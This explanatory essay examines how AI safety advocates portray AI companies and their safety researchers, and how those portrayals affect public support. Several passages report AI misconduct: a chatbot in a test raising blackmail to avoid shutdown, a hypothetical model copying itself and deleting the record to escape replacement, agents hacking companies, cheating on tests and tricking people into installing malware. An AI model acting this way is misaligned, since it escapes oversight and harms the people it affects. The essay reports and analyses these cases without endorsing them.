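# How AI safety advocates describe their relation to AI companies, and what this does to public support

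## Safety advocates, AI companies and what framing means

AI safety advocates are people and groups that try to persuade the public, officials or companies to support measures against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The systems they worry about come from a few AI companies (also called AI developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which train the most capable models. These companies also employ many of the researchers who work on making AI systems controllable and harmless (safety research), alongside others who work on making the systems more capable (capabilities research).

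Anyone who campaigns on AI safety therefore has to say, or at least imply, how safety researchers relate to the companies, whether as colleagues, critics, witnesses or opponents. This question hardly comes up in most other causes. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a history of the field's donors and organisations, Campos and Schiff compare the situation to one in which dedicated environmental activists and oil executives are close friends.

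The advocates do different kinds of work. The oldest research institute among them is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up AI development, and it began working on AI's dangers in 2005. Palisade Research, a newer institute, studies how AI systems can evade human control. Its founder, Jeffrey Ladish, used to be a security engineer at Anthropic. Policy groups such as the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) advise officials. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, campaigns in parliament and online. PauseAI and Stop AI protest against the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Protest groups may cause a radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups raise or lower support for its moderate ones.

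### The talent pipeline

For about a decade, the movement's money went mostly into persuading elites. Wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to persuade leading institutions to take existential risk seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The spending created a pipeline into jobs at AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US federal government.

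The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that when it began funding AI safety in 2015, the field was so small that it "primarily funded talent pipelines and early-stage research centers". Berger's main example is MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers. MATS started as a student side project, received a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, and had five fellows in its first cohort. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, and Berger adds that they are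 a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

Safety advocates and AI companies also have personal and financial ties. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start Anthropic, and Anthropic's early investors included Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another of the movement's main donors.

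Money from AI companies has recently begun to fund safety work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 table that rests partly on estimates, ranks the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, third among the year's expected funders, at $250 million. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the price of the company's stock-market debut. Nobody yet knows how much of that will go to AI safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the companies is coming to depend on their value. An example is Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Coefficient Giving funds. OpenAI brought it in to help investigate how OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems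 of another firm, Hugging Face.

Campos and Schiff think such ties may make the movement's core organisations reluctant to fund work that the industry would find too hostile. They are judging incentives more than reporting on particular grants, but some insiders agree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Washington Post of "a real risk" that many in the movement are "too cozy with AI companies". Recruitment now also runs in the other direction, as Coefficient Giving urges staff at the companies to consider leaving and starting their own safety projects.

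### Inside game and outside game

Advocates call working within companies and government the "inside game" and pressuring them from outside the "outside game". A safety researcher at a company who argues for giving safety work more computing power is playing the inside game, as is an adviser who drafts a memo for a minister.

Most of the inside game happens out of public view. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, a co-founder of CeSIA estimates that 70% of the organisation's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker. The adviser finds out what an official is working on that month, sends a short note about it, makes a useful introduction, and waits. Weeks or months later, the official calls with a question closer to the adviser's real concern. CeSIA used this method on the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme begun at the G7 in which companies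 publicly answer a list of questions about their practices. It made sure the list included questions about whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a system's risks become unreasonable.

A march in London in February 2026 is an example of the outside game. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. They demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause in the development of advanced AI. The march was meant to be seen, and the marchers were free to say what they thought of the companies.

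The inside and outside games overlap. ControlAI, for example, has used its access to brief more than 140 British lawmakers as part of a public campaign. Still, the choice of game affects what an advocate can say. Insiders generally choose their words carefully and accept small improvements, according to *The invisible side of AI governance*, while outsiders are freer to talk of extinction. Advisers who want another meeting and researchers who want to keep their jobs have a reason not to call the companies reckless in public.

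### The turn to the mass public

The elite strategy had successes. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* credits repeated meetings between prominent safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, with the UK's AI safety institute and the first international AI Safety Summit. But such gains proved easy to undo. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI and that the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act.

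Some advocates had by then begun to seek a larger audience. MIRI had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but its president, Nate Soares, then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky and toured to promote it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the two met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and that Soares spoke the next month at a protest in San Francisco that began outside Anthropic's office.

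Much of the new effort goes through online video creators because they can reach far more people. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, while a single paid collaboration with a creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has funded 30 such projects, plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. FLI's *Digital Media Accelerator* invites creators to explain subjects ranging from misaligned goals to "Big Tech power concentration", so sponsored creators can give quite different accounts of what is wrong.

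The Frame Fellowship, a residential course in San Francisco, trains creators for this work. Its first cohort, in early 2026, had 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants. They made over 260 pieces of content in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views, its founder writes in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. A second cohort of 14 began in September, and *Meet the Fellows* lists several who were to work directly with safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety and MATS. These are the organisers' own figures, and views do not measure whether viewers were persuaded or remembered the video a week later.

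The circle of advocates has also widened to include groups without old friends at Anthropic. By the autumn of 2026, consumer and child-protection groups had joined, four of which sued to stop five companies from developing new models, as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* describes. In December, Pull the Plug marched through London with the support of Amnesty International and alongside opponents of new data centres, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

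### Frames and messengers

A frame is a choice of what to stress in describing an issue. The university page *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces a much-cited definition by Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent in a text, to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a recommended treatment. Campaigns usually condemn the same party they blame for the problem, so their frames tend to consist of a problem, a culprit and a remedy.

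Choosing which facts to emphasize can greatly affect how many people a message reaches, even when the facts themselves don't change. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised blackmail as a way to prevent it. The video flopped. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Spartz then found another detail deep in the company's paper and replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video went on to get 10 million views.

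WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (August 2026) contains all the parts of a frame. The problem is AI that has "gone rogue", and its example is a recent case in which Meta's AI hacked a company. The culprit is "a handful of tech billionaires" who race to make AI more powerful. The remedy is a pause until the companies can prove to independent evaluators that their systems are safe.

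By contrast, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named a problem and barely outlined a remedy, but it blamed no one. Nearly all the chief executives of the leading AI companies signed it, though they probably would not have signed the petition. Campos and Schiff attribute much of the news coverage to their signatures.

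The portrayal is the part of a frame that describes how safety researchers and AI companies relate to each other. The WeMove petition has one in its supporting text, which says that even the people who build AI think it is too dangerous and have asked governments to slow the race. This presents the companies' own staff as warning against the race that their employers are running. The 2023 statement implicitly portrayed researchers and executives as partners in a common concern by listing them together as signatories.

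A frame is part of the message, while the messenger is the person or organisation the audience hears it from. Either can change without the other. ControlAI, a campaign group in Britain, paid for an episode of *SciShow*, a popular science programme on YouTube, which reached 1.8 million views. The audience heard the message from the programme of Hank Green, a science educator it already knew, rather than from ControlAI. Green told Washington Post reporters in a statement that his own view leans towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If viewers of such an episode grow more worried, the cause could be the argument or their liking for the programme. Researchers can separate these causes only by giving the same words to different speakers, or different words to the same speaker. They do this in message tests, which show people different messages and compare their reactions.

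### Support, salience and mobilisation

People can respond to a campaign in several ways, so even a careful test may measure the wrong one. Support means agreeing with a policy, salience means ranking the issue as important, and mobilisation means acting on it, for example by signing a petition.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 700 favour a bill that would require independent safety tests before a company releases a new AI model, 40 name AI among the most important issues facing the country, and 5 have written to their representative. An advocacy group then runs advertisements that accuse the companies of gambling with people's lives. A month later, support for the bill has fallen to 670 because the tone put some people off, but 130 residents now name AI as a leading issue and 45 have written. If the group had instead run a mild appeal by a local doctor, support might have risen to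 760 while the other two numbers stayed the same. A pollster who asked only about support would call the accusatory advertisements a failure. But nine times as many residents have now written to the representative, who might well vote for the bill as a result.

The numbers are invented, but the gap is familiar to advocates. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer that a pause is already broadly popular with the American public and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found no mass mobilisation over AI in mid-2025. In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence, it wrote that people's grievances were fragmented and that many people were more infatuated with the new tools than afraid of them. The San Francisco protest of March 2026 drew between a few dozen and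 a couple of hundred people.

### What a portrayal can change

How advocates describe the companies can affect public trust, support for regulation and recruitment. Public trust here means how readily people believe what the companies, and those who warn about them, say about AI. Recruitment concerns a smaller group, the few thousand people who might do safety research, and whether they do it inside a company or elsewhere. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, has trouble competing for these people. It says some of those it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at the big companies and think the work there is about as useful.

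The last is the perceived legitimacy of safety work, meaning whether outsiders see it as an honest attempt to reduce a danger. Some critics suspect safetywashing, the use of safety work or safety language to make a company look more responsible than it is. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. Political groups with backing from Meta and OpenAI already accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. A campaign that treats every AI company as reckless might answer that charge and win votes for a strict law, but it might also persuade a talented graduate that no decent person takes a safety job at any of them.

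## Five ways advocates describe the companies and the researchers inside them

Advocates' publications from 2024 to 2026 contain five recurring portrayals of the AI companies. Each has a different culprit and a different role for the companies' safety researchers, who appear as partners, a conscience, captives, accomplices or witnesses. Advocates seldom name the portrayal they are using, and many use more than one.

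### Colleagues to be influenced

Safety researchers use this portrayal mostly when they talk to each other. For example, in the January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a careless company in which only about ten employees work on keeping its AI under control, with a minimal budget. He thinks these ten could still substantially reduce the risk the company poses if they are thoughtful, and he wants every major developer to have at least some staff like them. Because far more people worried about the risk will work outside such a company than inside it, he asks outsiders to prepare "exportable" research that the ten could apply.

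Shlegeris openly calls some of his imagined developers irresponsible, but the blame has no consequences for them, since his remedy is more help for their safety staff. He treats the researchers as partners and asks for people, a budget and cooperation from outside.

A reader then asked whether fewer safety people should quit in protest (*Does this imply that fewer safety people should quit leading labs*). One participant made an exception for Anthropic, saying that so many people there would already try to use reasonable safety techniques that one more adds little. Another thought Shlegeris far overestimates the influence and resources of safety staff at a company in a hurry. The portrayal depends on that influence, because safety staff who cannot change what their employer does are more like captives than partners.

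### Better and worse companies

Twice a year, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives AI companies letter grades. For the July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire that the companies could fill in. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

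FLI hopes the grades will create "reputational pressure" to counter commercial incentives. Grading the companies this way puts most of the blame on those at the bottom and implies that they should catch up with those at the top. It treats safety researchers as something like a company's conscience. Their work counts in the company's favor, and FLI cites technical research as one reason Anthropic ranks first.

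A ranking can also criticize every company it ranks. No company in the index got better than a D+ for existential safety, and the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying in the institute's release that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". People who followed the news of the index could therefore learn that Anthropic was rated the most careful company and that Tegmark thinks AI companies, Anthropic included, are heading for disaster.

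### Competitors trapped in a race

In this portrayal, the companies' situation is to blame. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and a company whose rivals slow down gets ahead by speeding up. Each company therefore does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

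Executives can endorse this description because it accuses nobody. On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading companies released a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By the next day it had 1,224 signatures, including that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it. According to a count on the first evening, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

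The employees wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the employees, said "they don't want a pause". The researchers and their chief executives come across as captives who can see the danger but cannot stop by themselves.

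Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though that outcome "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would hold, the authorities would close it at once, and its engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz partly agrees but thinks the vagueness was necessary to get the signatures, since a blunter text would have had fewer and less senior signatories.

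Protesters have a sharper version. Stop The AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco protest of March 2026, demanded only that every chief executive publicly promise to pause if all the other companies did the same. SFist (2026) remarked that the group did not spell out what a pause should accomplish. But the demand answers the prisoner's dilemma well, because an executive who makes the promise gives up nothing unless all the others join. An executive who refuses can therefore no longer blame competition.

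For its next march, in June, Stop The AI Race reminded readers that Amodei had said at Davos he would "figure something out" if he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were the only ones in the race. It also accused Anthropic of quietly dropping, in February, its commitment to pause, and OpenAI of weakening its own commitments while it restructured into a for-profit corporation. These complaints are about choices particular companies made, so they fit badly with the idea that nobody in the race has a choice.

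### A harmful industry

PauseAI US treats AI companies the way the environmental movement treats oil companies. Its organiser Felix De Simone, who began his career in environmental policy, told Transformer in late 2025 that he had learned from climate campaigning that "we shouldn't trust industry, nor should we allow it to set the narrative". He said Exxon and others had knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels. He also complained that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into "good guys" and "bad guys", when all of them take part in "the same race to the bottom".

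De Simone describes the same race as the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier". Their statement uses the race to explain why a company cannot stop, but De Simone considers the race itself the offence and every company in it guilty.

The comparison with Exxon is only partly apt, because AI executives have been fairly open about the general danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Advocates can therefore more easily accuse the companies of going ahead despite what they know than of hiding it. De Simone's advice about who sets the narrative applies to either accusation.

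Campaigners who see the industry this way do not find FLI's grades useful. Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die'* (2026) reports that about a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public, against its race towards ever more powerful models. Soon afterwards Elliot Callender was on hunger strike there. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that he wanted the company to stop using AI to improve AI, to put all its money into lobbying for a treaty, and to "directly warn their users about their product". Campaigners often ask the makers of dangerous goods for such warnings.

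The broadest text of this kind is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI published on 4 March 2026. It was drafted over several workshops, and the coalition behind it met in New Orleans in late January to ratify it. The preamble describes a "race to replace" people, first as creators and companions and then in most jobs and decisions. The declaration then lists 33 principles. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Another calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited systems aimed at children or for catastrophic harm. Others would replace industry self-regulation with independent oversight and deny AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them.

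FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, was blunter in the press release, Hardin (2026), *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*. He called the movement "an immune response to Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans" and accused the companies of harming children and concentrating power in the hands of a few billionaires.

Few supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* come from AI safety. The organizations include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's main union federation; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; the Congress of Christian Leaders; and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. Individual supporters include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The declaration's website also shows the logos of ControlAI and Pause AI. A teachers' union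 has long experience of arguing about children and jobs, and it can do so through the declaration without taking a position on how likely extinction is. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so they are not bound to each line.

FLI cites polling in which 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to chatbots. An Anthropic employee could agree with both statements, so the figures are weak evidence that the public shares the coalition's view of the industry.

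None of the 33 principles mentions the companies' safety researchers. The idea that these researchers are accomplices comes from the street protests. Dozens of people marched through San Francisco on 17 September 2026 and called on employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to leave their jobs and push for internationally agreed limits, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). The appeal made no exception for people who work on safety.

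### Testimony by insiders

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said they believed in the technology's benefits, then listed its risks, from deeper inequality to human extinction. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

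According to The Hill, the employees asked companies not to make staff sign agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to support "a culture of open criticism". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection would not help them because it covers reports of illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about involved nothing illegal.

Advocates here describe the researchers as witnesses and fault the company, as their employer, for silencing them. The demands would not have slowed AI development at all. Such testimony gives the public a reason to worry but leaves others to propose a remedy.

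Insiders were more accusing by the autumn of 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Fortune, 2026). That same week Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that staff might ask themselves whether to leave, and encouraged those who remained to ask "how to use your leverage in staying" (The Irish Times).

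### How the companies define safety

The companies have their own account of what safety is and who provides it. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability" and took the top 25 relevant results from each, finishing in July 2025. About half were blog-style updates, and most of the rest were opinion pieces.

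They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how the wording of a text gives some people authority and relieves others of responsibility. Two of the researchers developed a list of codes, such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Metaphors", from samples of the documents. One of them then applied the codes to all the documents, and the team compared the patterns.

They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who is accountable for harm once it has happened. The companies welcomed regulation in principle but wanted it light. Anthropic asked for rules "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability for AI. In the documents, the companies presented safety as a cycle of foreseeing harms, testing their models, restricting them and collecting feedback.

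On this account, nobody can make a model fully safe before release, so gradual release becomes part of the safety work. OpenAI wrote that there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The companies also drew authority from their committees, their expert advisers and their closeness to the technology. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to deal with AI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Anthropic compared its tests to the monitoring of nuclear power stations and the test flights of new aircraft.

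De and colleagues conclude that such language makes the companies look like the natural stewards of AI and narrows the room for outside control. The quotations support much of this, especially the contrast between talk of responsibility and silence about liability. The study is weaker on motive. For example, Google conceded that it would be "undemocratic" to leave some decisions about AI to companies, and De and colleagues interpret even this as a way of reinforcing Google's authority over all other decisions. If claiming power and disclaiming it both strengthen a company's authority, it is hard to think of anything a company could write that would count against the thesis. The researchers acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and do not generalise. They also had no access to internal documents and did not test how readers react.

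Of the five descriptions, the one of the companies as colleagues is closest to how the companies describe themselves. They offer governments and researchers a partnership in which the companies still make most of the decisions.

### Safetywashing

Critics who distrust this self-description call it safetywashing, after "greenwashing", the environmental movement's name for publicity that makes a polluting company look clean. A company can safetywash with words, like those De and colleagues collected, or with real research.

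Research is the more awkward case for the safety movement. Transformer described a worry that the work of safety advocates inside the companies could serve as safetywashing while the companies carried on "full steam ahead". This could happen even if the researchers are sincere, because a team can publish an honest paper about a real flaw and the company can then cite it as proof of its care without changing its plans. One way to check is to ask whether the safety work has ever delayed or stopped something the company wanted to do.

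A company that promises to halt development at some danger threshold gets credit immediately but gives up nothing until a model nears the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading companies had weakened or voided such promises, which they called "moving goalposts". Safetywashing could explain this, and so could the race portrayal, in which the companies meant their promises but found they could not keep them unless their competitors did the same. The companies' published material does not show which explanation is right.

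### One test report, five readings

Suppose a company places its new model in a simulated office and lets it discover that a successor will replace it in the morning. In 12 of 100 runs, the model copies itself to another server and deletes the record. The company's safety team writes a report on the test, which the company publishes the day it releases the model. Advocates could respond in any of the following ways.

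| Portrayal | Who is at fault | The safety team | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues to be influenced | Nobody in particular; the model needed more work | Partners who caught the problem | More staff and computing power for the team, and help from outside researchers |
| Better and worse companies | Rivals that ran no such test or kept the results to themselves | The conscience of a fairly good company | The same test, with published results, at every company |
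| Competitors trapped in a race | The pressure to release before a rival does | Captives who saw the problem and could not hold up the launch | An agreement that lets all companies delay together |
| A harmful industry | The company, which sold a product it knew to be dangerous | Accomplices whose report makes the release look careful | A ban on the release, and liability for the executives |
| Testimony by insiders | Managers who decided what to leave out of the report | Witnesses | Protection for staff who describe the unpublished results |

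The company itself would describe the test as one round of the safety cycle, in which its team looked for a fault, found one, and is now working on a fix.

Similar cases have occurred in the real world. By the time of the September march, OpenAI had disclosed six instances of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, and people were debating them when protesters asked its staff to quit. State legislators reacted differently to reports of AI agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, they called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and pointed to the danger if researchers "cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue". The legislators mention the race between the companies,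 but they describe the researchers as people whose methods are not good enough yet, rather than as accomplices.

How advocates interpret companies' test results may also affect what companies publish. FLI grades companies on how much information they share, so a company can gain from releasing an embarrassing result. If advocates instead use each such result as evidence against the company that released it, a company can limit the damage by publishing less.

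### Which portrayals fit together

Testimony combines easily with most of the other portrayals because it provides facts and a speaker without prescribing a remedy. "Pacing the Frontier" combines it with the portrayal of a race. The employees' claims about competitive pressure were familiar, but it was news that more than a thousand of them made those claims together. Testimony is harder to combine with the portrayal of a harmful industry, because the audience has to accept the same people as accomplices and as honest witnesses. Campaigners can avoid this problem by relying on employees who have resigned, but if everyone who is worried resigns, nobody will be left inside to report on the next model.

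People who accept that the race cannot be stopped, and that one company is better than the rest, have most of an argument for helping that company win, a conclusion advocates may not want. Fortune reports that Coxon described his former colleagues at Anthropic as understanding the risks but being "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

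De Simone thinks that ranking the companies is incompatible with opposing the industry. FLI does both, and so do some of the people around it. David Krueger, for example, sat on the panel that graded the companies and founded Evitable, a nonprofit that signed the declaration. Trazzi, an organiser of Stop The AI Race, also lists him among the speakers at an earlier protest. The two positions are consistent as long as the grades show how far every company falls short of an acceptable standard. They conflict when someone has to choose a company to buy from or work for, because the index favours Anthropic and De Simone would reject all of the companies.

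Protesters can march together to demand a pause while holding quite different views of what the companies have done wrong. Trazzi quotes an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half of the participants come from AI safety circles and half from groups that oppose data centres.

Advocates who describe the companies as colleagues and those who describe them as a harmful industry disagree most directly about whether people should work there. Shlegeris wants at least a few careful people at every major developer, including the irresponsible ones, while the September marchers wanted employees to walk out. A safety researcher at OpenAI cannot follow both, but Mishkin's coalition tries to help her whichever she chooses.

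## The arguments for cooperating with the companies and for opposing them

The question of whether a careful person should work at an AI company is part of an older dispute about strategy, which the blogger Scott Alexander described on Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists formed one "fossil fuel community", in which Exxon and Shell did "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace did "fossil fuel safety". Everyone in it would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron.

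Alexander thought AI safety did work this way, and readers of his posts on the subject most often asked him why the movement was not more hostile to the companies. The hostility he had in mind was legal and nonviolent, such as giving a friend a cool look for taking a capabilities job, or lobbying for rules heavy enough to hold the industry back, as American rules did to nuclear power. He found the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim".

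### Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

Alexander feared that several teams close together would race and cut corners on safety, whereas one careful team with a clear lead could take its time. He thought a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most damage to those that could be shamed, which in 2022 he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in or their staff quit, the lead would pass to companies that cared less, such as Facebook or Salesforce. He asked whether we would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044.

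The answer depends on how much safer the leader is than its successor and on how long the delay lasts. Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates, and that a delay from 2030 to 2060 might leave time for a revolution in safety research. The companies also may not differ much in safety, since the Future of Life Institute gave even the best of them poor marks for existential safety. The institute did not grade Salesforce, so even a well-informed observer could not say in 2022 who would take the lead next.

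His own history of the field also counts against his argument, because friendly relations had led to more companies racing. People worried about AI risk helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind.

A law would not punish only the conscientious companies, because it would bind every company in the country. Alexander considered a coalition of organised labour, anti-tech conservatives, civil libertarians and people worried about unfair algorithms, similar to the one that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* four years later. He also considered letting three big companies keep the research to themselves on condition that they went slowly. He hated that idea as "a sort-of-libertarian" but would have accepted it. American law would not bind China, though, and an agreement with China sounded very hard to him. When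 AI policy specialists asked him whether it was harder than the technical problem of making AI safe, he conceded that it might not be.

The alliance also gives safety researchers well-funded teams and access to the newest models, which they could hardly get elsewhere. Alexander feared that a movement that declared war on the companies might lose all this. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, argued in 2023 that public advocacy could instead make companies more willing to grant access. She reasoned that evaluators who rely on a company's goodwill have to worry about losing access, but a company under enough public pressure might beg them to inspect its models so that people and the government would leave it alone. She cited a precedent from animal advocacy, where one charity celebrated an investment by the meat producer Tyson Foods in a start-up that grows meat from cells, while another was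 running a social media campaign against Tyson.

Events in 2026 fit Elmore's expectation slightly better. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate its agents in the same year that protesters targeted its offices and staff. But Redwood was not among the protesters, so we can't infer from this case how OpenAI would treat an evaluator that attacked it.

Alexander also worried that the movement could lose potential recruits. Most AI researchers who do not yet work on safety are students, academics or open-source contributors, and he judged them neutral to positive about safety work. If the movement did all it could to stop AI research, they might come to see it as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, "as a hostile faction trying to destroy their way of life". Evidence about researchers' careers could show whether he was right.

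Lastly, friendly companies might agree to stopgap measures. Alexander knew of a team trying to get companies to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and he noted that Demis Hassabis sometimes talked about slowing DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence. Voluntary promises have held up poorly since then. For example, the companies have weakened their commitments to pause.

Moderate laws have a better record, though some advocates dispute this. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) treats California's Senate Bill 1047 as proof that moderation achieves nothing. The 2024 bill covered only very large or costly models, and required published safety protocols, yearly outside audits, whistleblower protection and a means of shutting a model down in an emergency. The leading companies still opposed it heavily, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The post likens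 the advocates to Neville Chamberlain after the invasion of Poland, and questions whether the companies would let any serious policy pass. But one veto is weak evidence that moderation fails, because legislators in several states have since passed safety laws with similar requirements for the most advanced models.

### Ngo's warning about power

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024) argues that safety advocates can provoke resistance without attacking anyone. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. His argument consists of three claims, each building on the one before.

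Ngo began by claiming that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours people who share its worries when hiring and making grants, tries to keep some research secret, and recruits students. Ngo did not accuse anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody gets much done without some power. But he thought the community went further than most advocacy groups because it cares so much about results, feels such urgency, and focuses on elites. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the community's stated motives are sincere when a cover story would lead to the same behaviour.

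He then claimed that people resist those who gather power, whatever reasons they give. His examples were criticism of companies that kept their models private, hostility to billionaire philanthropy, journalism that presented AI safety as a conspiracy, complaints from AI ethicists about whose values AI systems would follow, and a movement for faster, open-source AI. He thought this resistance was sensible, because people so often invent good arguments for what they already wanted to do. AI companies seek power too, but he thought the public already took this into account.

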